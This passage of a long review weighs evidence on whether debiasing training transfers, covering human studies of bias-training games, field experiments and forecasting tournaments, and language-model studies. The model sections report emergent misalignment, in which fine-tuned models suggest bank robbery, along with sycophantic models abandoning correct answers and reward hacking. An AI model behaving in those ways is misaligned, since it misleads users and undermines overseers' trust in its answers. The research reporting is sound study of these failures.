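These are large gains for an hour or less of training, and roughly three quarters of the game's effect lasted for two or three months. People who watched the videos were better at naming and recognising the biases immediately afterwards, but people who played the games committed them less. In the first experiment, the video group scored 69 out of 100 on bias knowledge and the game group scored 59. Knowing about a bias was evidently a different skill from avoiding it, so Morewedge and colleagues suggested that practice and personal feedback made the games more effective.

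The experiments don't establish that explanation, though it is plausible. The game lasted twice as long as the video and taught more rules. In the first experiment, half of the players completed only the first of the three rounds, and their overall improvement didn't differ significantly from that of people who played the whole game. In the second experiment, the game's advantage at twelve weeks wasn't quite statistically significant. The gains on anchoring are particularly uncertain because answers to the anchoring questions agreed poorly with one another. Korteling and colleagues considered the anchoring results meaningless.

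A more serious problem is that both experiments lacked an untrained group. Their effect sizes, such as 1.68 for the first game immediately after training, compare people with their own earlier scores, so they aren't comparable with the much smaller figures from cognitive training, which measure the advantage over a control group. People may also improve from taking similar tests repeatedly. Rhodes, Kopecky and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Decision Making With Serious Games*, independently evaluated several of the Sirius games and included people who watched a video unrelated to biases. Korteling and colleagues report that even these people were less biased weeks later than straight after the video. The games still had a larger effect, so practice at the test probably accounts for only some of the gain.

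The developers had also spent years improving the games. *The Design and Development of Serious Games Using Iterative Evaluation* (2021) describes how they changed the teaching and the design after repeated rounds of experiments and play-testing. This is a sensible way to make a good lesson, but if the rounds used similar tests, the final games may have suited those tests unusually well.

### Taught and untaught formats

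Morewedge and colleagues called the gains "domain-general", and their main evidence is a comparison within the first experiment. They measured confirmation bias with six kinds of problem, only three of which the game had taught. Both of Wason's puzzles were among the six, but the game taught only one of them. Judging by the works the researchers cite, it was the number triples rather than the cards.

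Immediately after training, players had improved by 0.78 standard deviations on the taught formats and 0.79 on the untaught ones, a transfer ratio of about 1 in those units. After adjustment for their scores before training, players did slightly better on the taught formats, as expected. The similar gains are strong evidence that the correction carries over to the same bias in a new format (step 2), and they are hard to explain if players had only memorised the solutions to particular puzzles.

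Eight weeks later, the gain on the taught formats had shrunk to 0.24, while the gain on the untaught formats was still 0.65. This is surprising, because people had practised only the taught formats. Differences in question difficulty may explain it, and the adjusted comparison found no significant difference between taught and untaught formats at eight weeks. The follow-up supports the claim that some of the transfer lasted, but the precise figures deserve little weight.

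Each experiment measured only the three biases that its own game and video had taught, so the results can't show that people's decision-making improved generally. City, University of London, where the researcher Irene Scopelliti worked, nevertheless announced that the games had improved people's "general decision-making abilities". Scopelliti said that the games' effects could extend to different contexts because the games changed the decision-maker instead of a single decision. The results on untaught formats partly support her claim.

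### Other games and a text

Other teams in the same line of research found that bias training could work, but less consistently. In the game MACBETH, players try to prevent terrorist attacks by gathering and weighing intelligence. *Implicit and explicit training in the mitigation of cognitive bias* (2014) compared the game with a video in an experiment with 703 people. The game reduced biases more than the video did when it taught players about the biases explicitly and they played it repeatedly.

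Dunbar, Jensen and colleagues (2017) tested MACBETH again in *Mitigation of Cognitive Bias with a Serious Game*. In their first experiment, average scores for avoiding confirmation bias rose from 10.2 to 13.0 on a 28-point scale, and were 13.1 eight weeks later. People who played again a week later scored 15.1, compared with 11.5 for those who played once and 9.1 for those who watched the video. It made no difference whether players got feedback during or after the game, or whether a session lasted 30 or 60 minutes.

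The same experiment's results were less favourable for the fundamental attribution error. Training should make people rely less on personality, relative to the situation, when they explain behaviour. Before training, people rated explanations based on personality an average of 0.16 points higher than those based on the situation, on a scale from 1 to 11. They rated them 0.71 points lower just after training but only 0.17 points lower after eight weeks, so about three fifths of the change had disappeared. This is easy to miss because the ratings for personality stayed down, but by then the ratings for the situation had also fallen.

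Korteling and colleagues describe several other experiments, whose results depend on both the bias and the game. A game called *Heuristica* reduced confirmation bias, the attribution error and the bias blind spot for eight weeks. *Serious Efforts at Bias Reduction* compared a 30-minute game with a 30-minute video on the same three biases. The game reduced confirmation bias and the attribution error for eight weeks, but it outperformed the video only on confirmation bias. Neither reduced the blind spot. In the independent evaluation, two of the games outperformed a video on the same biases immediately, but none did after twelve weeks.

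In an experiment covered by Korteling and colleagues' review, Lee and colleagues taught people about anchoring and representativeness biases with a slideshow, a game, or the slideshow followed by the game. Either method alone reduced most of the representativeness errors at first, but these gains had significantly diminished within four weeks. The gains from the combination lasted. This resembles the earlier result with the law of large numbers, where a rule and examples together worked better than either alone.

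Aczel and colleagues tried a different kind of training, which taught people to recognise analogies between situations in which a bias occurs. The only improvement that lasted four weeks was in a combined score for four statistical biases, such as ignoring sample size. Statistical rules may be easier to teach than other corrections, because they are precise and the learner can tell when an answer is wrong.

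### Training inside and outside the story

In *Battling bias*, Poos, van den Bosch and Janssen (2017) pointed out that earlier comparisons of games with videos had usually changed the lesson along with the medium. They gave 80 people, in four groups of 20, the same two murder mysteries, either as a Sherlock Holmes video game or as a written story. Half of those in each format received training during the first mystery. The training explained how a detective's conclusion might rest on a first impression or on one-sided evidence, gave a real-life example and a strategy for avoiding the mistake, and had participants practise on events in the story.

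The training worked as well on paper as in the game, which took about twice as long. This counts against the idea that games are especially good at reducing bias. It is compatible with the view that practice matters, since people practised the same strategies in both formats.

The transfer results are more puzzling because the two biases showed opposite patterns. On the second mystery, which included no training, trained people chose biased explanations of a suspect's behaviour 10 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for untrained people. On separate questions about other characters and situations, the training made no difference to this error. Training did not significantly reduce confirmation bias within the mystery, but on the separate questions trained people's biased answers fell from 62 to 45 percent, while untrained people stayed at 68 percent.

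Poos and colleagues suggested that the rich detail of the mystery may have made confirmation bias hard to resist, and that the short separate questions were easier. The questions about other people's behaviour repeated some of the same general answers, which may have encouraged superficial responses. Both explanations are reasonable, but they came after the results. With groups this small, the contrast between the two biases could also be partly due to chance. The experiment shows that a correction can carry over to new material without a game, and that success with one bias is a poor guide to success with another.

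### The missing test of untrained biases

Supporters of this view accept that training often fails to transfer. Morewedge and colleagues mention weather forecasters who judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge, and philosophers trained in logic whose moral judgments still depend on the order of the questions. A common explanation is that people fail to recognise that the lesson applies, and a course could address this by varying its examples and giving feedback.

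This defence is strongest for the same bias in new formats and subjects, where both the statistics lessons and the games gave positive evidence. There is almost no evidence on whether training carries over to other biases. Morewedge and colleagues' first game taught people to test hypotheses, and the second experiment used a ready-made test of anchoring, but nobody who had played only the first game took that test. Poos and colleagues came closer to testing this by including the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. Training did not improve people's scores on it, though they answered only three usable questions afterwards.

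There is also little evidence about real decisions. The telephone survey did not remind students of their training, but it collected only opinions. A later experiment trained business students with one of the Sirius games and examined a decision they made in a case exercise outside the training session. In the other game studies, nearly all participants knew they were answering questions for the same research project that had trained them.

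If this position holds for language models, developers should get broader transfer by teaching a general procedure, such as checking whether a user's remark contains any evidence, and showing it at work in several formats and subjects. They could use worked examples in supervised fine-tuning and give feedback on the model's own attempts through reinforcement learning. Goudarzi and colleagues found an advantage for training on a shared method in mathematics, which is consistent with this prediction. Based on the human evidence, the transfer ratio should be close to 1 for the same bias in a new format, and lower when the subject and setting also change and the prompt gives no hint that a bias is at issue. Neither the statistics lessons nor the games provide a figure for transfer to a different bias.

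## The case that language models are too different for the human record to apply

There is good reason to doubt the assumption behind both predictions so far, that correcting a language model is roughly like teaching a person. A model uses largely the same parameters to write code, give medical advice and answer someone who remarks "I think the answer is B". Fine-tuning on one task changes parameters the others depend on, so it can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Brains reuse their parts too, so this alone doesn't prove that training spreads further in models. But several recent experiments have found models generalising in ways that have no parallel in studies of human training.

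### Emergent misalignment

A striking example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions, wrote correct and incorrect answers, and trained separate models on the correct and incorrect sets. They then asked every model 44 questions on a wide range of topics. Every set of incorrect advice produced broad misalignment. For example, a model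 trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. The models trained on correct advice stayed aligned, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

These effects are large. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 percent of the time on prompts outside those subjects. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, which contains much less information than a written example, so the model's general bad behaviour probably drew on something it had already learned.

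Wang and colleagues looked for this with a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many components. One component was most active on text quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns many personas in pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text. Shifting towards a nasty or sarcastic persona makes bad advice more probable, along with the persona's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar components to web documents about villains and domination.

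Nothing in the human record resembles this. The gain that Thorndike and Woodworth's participant W. made with verbs hardly carried over to other parts of speech, whereas training on car maintenance led these models to suggest bank robbery. The spread has limits, however. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it was broad but uneven across test questions. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned.

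### Games and mathematics

In studies with active control groups, training people in chess or video games brings almost no gain in other abilities. Small language models have gained more from games. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on two games to train a model that reads text and images. In one game, the model steered a snake towards apples and away from a rival snake. In the other, it judged whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The training data included 36,000 examples of each game and no mathematics problems. The model's average score rose from 47.7 to 50.6 percent on three mathematics tests and from 44.8 to 57.1 percent on two geometry tests.

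Xie and colleagues also trained a model on the snake game with random moves marked as correct, a reasonable equivalent of an active control group. It averaged 49.4 percent across mathematics, geometry and counting problems about scenes of blocks, compared with 49.1 before training and 62.3 after training with the correct moves. So the model trained with the correct moves must have learned something useful from the game itself.

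The model may have learned some mathematics from the snake game itself, because the prompts included hints on how to reason, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple along the grid. Snake training alone raised the mathematics score from 47.7 to 49.4 with these hints, but only to 48.0 without them. The scores on geometry and the block scenes still improved considerably without the hints. The training method also mattered, since supervised fine-tuning on the same snake data lowered the mathematics score to 38.0 and the geometry score to 32.1.

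In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. One small model's average on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent. Late in training, it worked through possible cases one at a time in 72 percent of its games and 71 percent of its mathematics solutions, so this habit may be the element they share. Playing against a random opponent didn't help.

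That small model had only been pretrained. A model that already followed instructions gained 2.0 points, and one already trained to reason gained 1.4. Much of the small model's larger gain may therefore have come from learning to use abilities it already had.

A common objection to claims that reinforcement learning teaches models to reason is that it may only bring out abilities they already have. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics using random rewards. Its score on a standard test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. The random rewards had strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning by writing computer code, which rose from 65 percent of answers to over 90. Such rewards often failed to help models from other families. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers another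 explanation, that this kind of training can activate shortcuts to memorised answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that gains credited to reinforcement learning should at least exceed those achievable by prompting the original model better.

The objection only partly succeeds against the game studies. Both relied mainly on Qwen models, but the random signals they tested brought little or no gain. Releasing an existing ability could also be what a bias correction needs to do. Nisbett argued that people already have rough statistical rules and mostly need help noticing when to use them. If a model can already work out that "I think the answer is B" is not evidence, a little training might get it to apply that insight widely. How widely would depend on what the model had learned in pretraining, which differs between model families and which experiments on people cannot reveal.

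### Bayesian teaching

The experiment closest to debiasing is in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025). It concerns Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. To apply it, one multiplies the initial probability of each possible explanation by the probability of the new evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

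In each of the experiment's five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model is not told the user's preferences among these features. An ideal reasoner starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely, then rules out those that conflict with the user's choices. It predicts the user's choice correctly 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

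The untrained models learned almost nothing from the later rounds. Gemma, a small model from Google, was right 37 percent of the time after both the first round and the last. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that without special training, models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. People improved from 39 to 47 percent, which was also well short of the ideal.

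Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on flights alone, training them to imitate the ideal reasoner's recommendations, including its mistaken early guesses. They tested the models on new sets of flights, on hotels, and on shopping for real products with written descriptions. The table shows final-round accuracy before and after this training.

| | Flights (trained) | Hotels | Web shopping |
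|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 76% | 37% → 66% | 54% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% → 75% | 41% → 65% | 59% → 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 68% | 36% → 59% | 43% → 69% |

If we use accuracy gains in place of bias reductions, the transfer ratio is 0.65 to 0.74 for hotels and 0.30 to 0.84 for shopping. Hotels are a new subject, but the task has the same structure. Shopping is a better example of step 3 on the five-step scale because it involves a much larger range of possible preferences. Models trained directly on shopping did better at it, so the transfer was incomplete.

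Qiu and colleagues also trained a second set of models on the user's actual choices, which helps show what transferred. Those choices are always right, but nobody could have predicted them so reliably from the evidence. These models improved too, but models trained to imitate the ideal reasoner did better by an average of 14 points on flights, 11 on hotels and 7 on shopping. For Qwen on shopping, the difference was only 3 points, so most of its 26-point gain came from something both kinds of training provided, perhaps just practice at using the user's feedback.

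Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined what the training had changed inside these models. They were able to extract an estimate of the user's preferences from Gemma's internal activity on the flight task. This estimate was closer to the ideal reasoner's in the Bayesian-taught version than in the version trained on correct choices. The Bayesian-taught version picked the ideal reasoner's flight 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the other version. When the researchers transplanted the better estimates into the version trained on correct choices, its choices improved, but not to the level of the Bayesian-taught version. So Bayesian teaching seems to have improved the model's inference about the user's preferences as well as its answers.

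Bayesian teaching is strong evidence against the view that corrections stay narrow, but it is weaker evidence that models are unlike people. Like people who were taught the law of large numbers, the models applied a general rule from one subject to others, and their gains shrank as the test became less like the lesson. The experiment doesn't show whether the models became less prone to any other bias.

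### Wanted and unwanted spread

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that bias corrections will spread. Emergent misalignment may be so broad because pretraining provides a familiar villain for the model to imitate, and it may provide no equally familiar character who ignores misleading cues and updates beliefs correctly. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that models' cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining, so much of the text a model learns from may work against a correction.

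Bad behavior doesn't always generalize, either. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Broad misalignment rose by less than 5 percentage points.

Correcting one fault in a model can also make another worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), methods that reliably reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) increased sycophancy. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four ways of reducing social stereotypes in ten models. Reducing one kind of stereotype often affected others, and most attempts damaged the models' general performance. Because this study looked at stereotypes rather than reasoning biases, and some of its methods involved no training, it raises the possibility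 that debiasing training has similar side effects but can't predict them.

In at least one case, a desired correction has spread from one subject to another. Wang and colleagues took the model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its general misalignment. A similar amount of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers misaligned. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on another subject corrected the general behaviour more easily than the specific habit, roughly the reverse of what the human record would suggest. This correction was also easier than most, because the retraining only had to restore a persona that the model had recently had.

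### Practice, setting and forgetting

The difference in the amount of practice also makes it risky to apply the human results to models. The laboratory lessons in statistics and the games for intelligence analysts took about an hour or less, whereas Xie and colleagues used 72,000 examples of two games. If people fail to transfer a lesson after a few examples, we learn little about what thousands of varied examples could do for a model. But people generalised the law of large numbers well from just three worked examples, so the extra examples may only make up for a model's slower learning.

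The settings of lessons and tests also differ more for people than for models. A doctor who learned about confirmation bias from a computer game has to remember it months later, in a clinic, while talking to a patient. A model usually receives both the training example and the real request as text in a prompt. This removes several of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions of distance, including physical setting and often modality, so Step 3 may be smaller for a model than for a person. Differences of subject and purpose remain, however, and a model that prepares accounts by working through files and software encounters the user's mistake in a very different context from an exam question.

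Finally, developers often fine-tune their models again, and figures for how long people retain a lesson don't help predict the effect.

### Losing a correction through later training

Later training can make a model more sycophantic even when the training examples seem harmless. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025) rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models on them. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by about 7 percentage points. When the user also stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Two models fine-tuned on cold versions of the same conversations did about as well as before or better, so the warmth caused the errors, not the fine-tuning itself. Scores on standard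 tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the problem.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo-3-7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. OLMo-3-7B is an open model whose developers publish each stage of its training. The rate was 12 percent after supervised fine-tuning and rose to 32 percent after the next stage, preference training, in which the model learns to favour one of two responses to each prompt. It stayed about the same through a final stage of reinforcement learning.

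The preference data contained no clear examples of giving in to users. But in about half of it, the preferred responses came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model, and the large one was 22.5 times as likely to give in. OLMo picked up the tendency from responses about other things. When Blank and colleagues used only this part of the data and swapped the preferred and rejected responses, OLMo's rate of giving in fell to 0.6 percent. This corrected the bias very effectively without clear examples of it, which has no obvious parallel in human teaching. But it would be a poor way to build a chatbot, since it also trains the model to prefer the smaller, weaker model's responses.

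Preference training doesn't always do this. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured different kinds of sycophancy in several model families and found that supervised fine-tuning generally increased it most, while preference training added little. Blank and colleagues' own tests on a second model suggest that the effect depends on where the preferred responses come from. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), models that had only been pretrained mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, while models with further training changed them more often. So this form of sycophancy, unlike many cognitive biases, seems to come mainly from the later stages of training, and another round of training could easily bring it back.

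Training that opposes a correction can undo it quickly. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that models fine-tuned against their earlier safety training soon returned to the behaviour they had after pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a related result from the same line of research, in which models given more of the desired training did better at first but deteriorated faster when trained against it. If cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining, corrections to them could be fragile in the same way.

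*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), however, reports that parameter changes which reduced stereotypes in a pretrained model still worked when added to versions trained to follow instructions. The type of later training probably matters too. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that models keep their earlier abilities better when they learn a new task through reinforcement learning than through supervised fine-tuning, because their responses change less. A bias correction might also survive reinforcement learning better, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured knowledge and skills rather than biases. None of these experiments trained a reasoning bias out of a model, fine-tuned the model on something unrelated, and then tested for the bias again, which would be the closest equivalent of the follow-up tests in people.

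## Whether debiasing training in people works outside the laboratory

The first two positions begin with a disagreement about people, mainly over whether someone who has learned to avoid a bias in exercises will also avoid it at work. If the narrow view is wrong about people, it loses much of its support as a forecast about models.

Kahneman doubted that debiasing training would help much outside the laboratory. In a 2018 interview quoted in an article for general readers by Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024), *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all*, he allowed that very long training might teach people to reason when something prompts them to. But "the world doesn't provide cues", he said, and in the heat of an argument most people forget the rules. A laboratory test does provide a cue, because people who have just had a lesson on confirmation bias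 and then receive a page of odd puzzles can guess what the researcher is looking for. A manager reading a sales forecast gets no such hint. If Kahneman is right, the laboratory gains could all be real and still disappear when the reminder does.

Few studies have tested debiasing training outside the laboratory. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviews 100 experiments on reducing bias, published between 1986 and 2022. Of the 32 that tried to change how people think, through training, warnings or feedback, 23 took place in a laboratory and only 5 in the field. Field experiments were more common among those that changed how options were presented (22 of 62).

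### The racing case

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports the most direct test of Kahneman's objection. The business school HEC Paris offered 318 graduate students free training that it said could improve their "managerial decision-making ability", and all but two volunteered. Each signed up for one of several sessions held over 20 days and spent 80 to 100 minutes on *Missing*, the game about Terry Hughes that had reduced three biases in the laboratory. During the same weeks or the month after, a different teacher gave each class a business case that wasn't on the syllabus. Nobody told the students that the game and the case were connected until the study was over.

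The case is modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Racing pays well if the engine holds, and withdrawing has a large and certain cost. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed before, with no clear pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures at races without a failure. The day of the race is cold, and only a student who compares the two graphs can see that the engine is almost certain to fail at low temperatures. A student who assumes that the team should race, and looks only for evidence to support racing, may never make the comparison.

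Students picked their own training sessions, so the researchers did not assign them to groups at random. Students counted as trained if they attended a session before the case, and as untrained if their session came afterwards or they did not attend. After the researchers excluded 26 students who might have known the case, 182 trained and 108 untrained students remained. Of the untrained students, 72.2 percent chose to race, which was the inferior option, compared with 58.8 percent of the trained students.

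The difference is 13.4 percentage points, a relative reduction of just under 19 percent from 72.2 percent. The abstract as first printed gave 29 percent, and the 2024 article repeated that figure, but the journal society's page for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* now gives 19. If the effect is real, training changed the decision of roughly one student in seven, and most trained students still made the wrong choice. The estimate is also imprecise, since the margin of error calculated from the group sizes runs from about 2 to 24 points.

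To teach players about confirmation bias, the game used Wason's card puzzle (the citations in the earlier laboratory study had suggested the number triples instead), a problem about which ingredient made a cake turn out well, and a choice of questions for finding out whether someone is an extravert. The racing case differed from all three in subject and structure, and students met it in a different room, with a different teacher and for a different purpose. The case fits step 3 on the five-step scale in almost every respect, although no engine or money was really at risk. The students also knew they had recently volunteered for training in managerial decisions, and a business case is one, so some may have been more on their guard than Kahneman's manager would be.

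After the case, most of the students filled in questionnaires on the other two biases that the game had taught. Trained students scored better than untrained students by 0.50 standard deviations on bias blind spot and by 0.63 on the tendency to explain behaviour by character. The effect on the racing decision works out at about 0.33 on the same scale, which gives a rough transfer ratio of between half and two thirds. The comparison mixes different biases, but both sets of results come from largely the same students.

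### Early and late volunteers

Better students may have signed up for earlier sessions, which could explain the effect. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for gender, work experience, English proficiency, grades and scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and the effect remained. It also remained after they added business-school admission test scores, which they had for about two thirds of the students. They then looked only at students who had played the game shortly before or shortly after the case, since these students should be more alike.

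| Students included | Untrained who raced | Trained who raced |
|---|---|---|
| All 290 | 72.2% | 58.8% |
| Played within 3 days of the case (94) | 72.7% | 48.0% |
| Played within 2 days (75) | 76.0% | 48.0% |
| Played within 1 day (50) | 85.7% | 50.0% |

If the gap existed only because the early volunteers were better at making decisions, it should have shrunk as the sessions got closer together. It grew instead, which is good evidence against that explanation. But the three smaller groups overlap, so they aren't three separate confirmations, and the margin of error for the smallest puts the gap anywhere from 6 to 54 points.

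A less welcome reason the gap might grow is that these trained students had only just played the game. Sellier and colleagues tested for fading by comparing 125 students who had trained up to 11 days before the case with 57 who had trained 43 to 52 days before it. They found no significant difference, with 56.8 and 63.2 percent choosing to race. But the published percentages imply that, in the first group, 24 of the 50 students who had played within the previous three days chose to race (48 percent), compared with 47 of the 75 who had played four to eleven days earlier (63 percent). Nearly all of the difference between the two groups therefore comes from students who had played within the previous three days. Across both groups, students who had trained earlier than that chose to race about 63 percent of the time, only 9 percentage points less than the untrained students, and that difference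 could be due to chance.

This split is post hoc and the groups are small, so it is more a reason for caution than a finding. The long-lag group is also hard to interpret because these students solved the case after the 20 days of training, when all their classmates had either trained already or missed their session. Most of the untrained students in the comparison must therefore have come from other classes. The experiment supports unprompted transfer within a few days of the lesson much better than it supports transfer after seven weeks.

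Trained students also scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, averaging 2.44 out of 3 compared with 2.18. Students took the test only once, after the case, so the experiment cannot show whether this difference existed before the game. The game could have made them more reflective. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes an earlier experiment in which a short debiasing lesson raised scores on a similar test, although that lesson ended by telling people to rely on reflection in the next task. Poos and colleagues found no such gain from their training. Reflection scores did not predict who chose to race, so the difference in scores is unlikely to explain the main result.

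### Better reasoning or more caution

Two coders who didn't know which students had trained counted the arguments in the written answers. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, but did not give significantly more against it. Sellier and colleagues concluded that training had reduced the one-sided search for support, but acknowledged that students may have written their reasons to fit a decision they had already made.

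According to a footnote, the coders also rated how fully each answer dealt with temperature, the key to the case, and found no difference between the two groups. This fits the account less well, because if training had led students to discover the pattern in the two graphs, they would presumably have written about it more. However, the rating did not distinguish answers that used temperature correctly from those that used it to argue for racing, so it may have missed a real difference.

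Perhaps the training just made students more cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, whichever they chose. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for confidence and the effect of training narrowly survived, but confidence in an answer isn't the same as a preference for safe options. A second version of the case, in which the data favoured racing, would have distinguished the two explanations, because students who had learned to weigh evidence would race and those who had merely become cautious would still withdraw.

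The psychologist Hal Arkes argued in 1991 that biases often come from rules of thumb that serve people well most of the time, so training people to distrust them could make decisions worse. Sellier and colleagues reply that their training improved the decision. It did, but they tested it on a case written so that the tempting answer was wrong, which leaves open Arkes's concern about the many occasions when the tempting answer is right. The best evidence on those occasions is still Fong and colleagues' check for overuse of the law of large numbers, which found some harm, though much less than the benefit.

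Sellier and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and two of the three researchers had helped test the game in the laboratory. In their 2024 article, they describe the result as a single field experiment that others need to replicate.

### National risk analysts

A newer study, *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), uses the same racing case but isn't a replication. The participants included 71 people who had contributed to the official risk assessment of an unnamed European country, more than half of the country's national risk analysts. These analysts estimate the probability and impact of events such as floods, pandemics and nuclear accidents. The comparison group was 118 master's students on courses related to risk.

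Everyone took a test, heard a 15-minute lecture on biases, worked through the racing case as a group, and took a second test. The case was part of the training here, whereas the Paris study used it to measure whether the training had worked. The tests used card puzzles and problems about identifying causes, some on general subjects and some on national risks. Fifty-six analysts and 116 students completed both tests.

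Confirmation bias fell in both groups and on both kinds of question. The analysts were less biased than the students from the start, even outside their own field. Heerma van Voss and colleagues had not predicted this. They had expected the students to gain more from training on the risk questions, but the two groups improved by similar amounts. Even at their best, the analysts still gave biased answers to about 35 percent of the questions and the students to about 45 percent.

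It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the training, because nobody took both tests without it. Half of the participants got one set of questions first and half got the other, so easier questions on the second test can't explain the improvement. But practice could, because a card puzzle is easier to recognise the second time. In the independent evaluation of the intelligence games, even people who had watched an unrelated video improved between tests. A control group that attended a different lecture between the tests would have shown how much practice contributed.

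The second test followed in the same session, so the study can't resolve Kahneman's objection either. It does show that experienced professionals still have this bias and that their scores can improve, both in their own field and outside it. Heerma van Voss and colleagues expect considerable benefits for national risk analysis, citing the Paris experiment to claim that such training works outside the laboratory, but they did not examine whether any analyst's risk estimates became more accurate.

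### Forecasting tournaments

Research on forecasting does measure accuracy about real events. IARPA, the agency behind the intelligence games, also ran a tournament in which university teams competed to predict world politics. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe their team's experiments in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. In the first year, they randomly assigned volunteers to no training, training in imagining different scenarios, or training in probability. Each course took about 45 minutes. The probability course taught volunteers to avoid overconfidence, confirmation bias and the neglect of base rates (how common something is in general). It also covered methods such as starting from how often similar events have happened and averaging several estimates.

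Over two years the volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. They could update their forecasts until a question closed, and questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens, and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent on yes-or-no questions gives 0.5.

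Both courses improved accuracy in the first year, and probability training did so again in the second. The table shows the scores of people who forecast alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
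| Year 2, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The tournament continued for two more years, and in each of its four years trained individuals scored between 6 and 12 percent better than untrained ones. These gains were modest, but they came from less than an hour of training and lasted for months. They were less consistent in teams. In the second year, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams in the first week a question was open, and no better in the last week.

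A 2024 reanalysis of these data by Hauenstein and colleagues tried to separate forecasting ability from strategic choices about questions and timing. Volunteers could choose which questions to answer and when, so they could look skilled by picking easy questions or by waiting until the outcome was nearly clear. In the best-fitting models, the apparent benefits of training and teamwork shrank or largely disappeared, and in some cases reversed. Mellers replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that knowing which questions to answer, and when, is part of being a good forecaster, and proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

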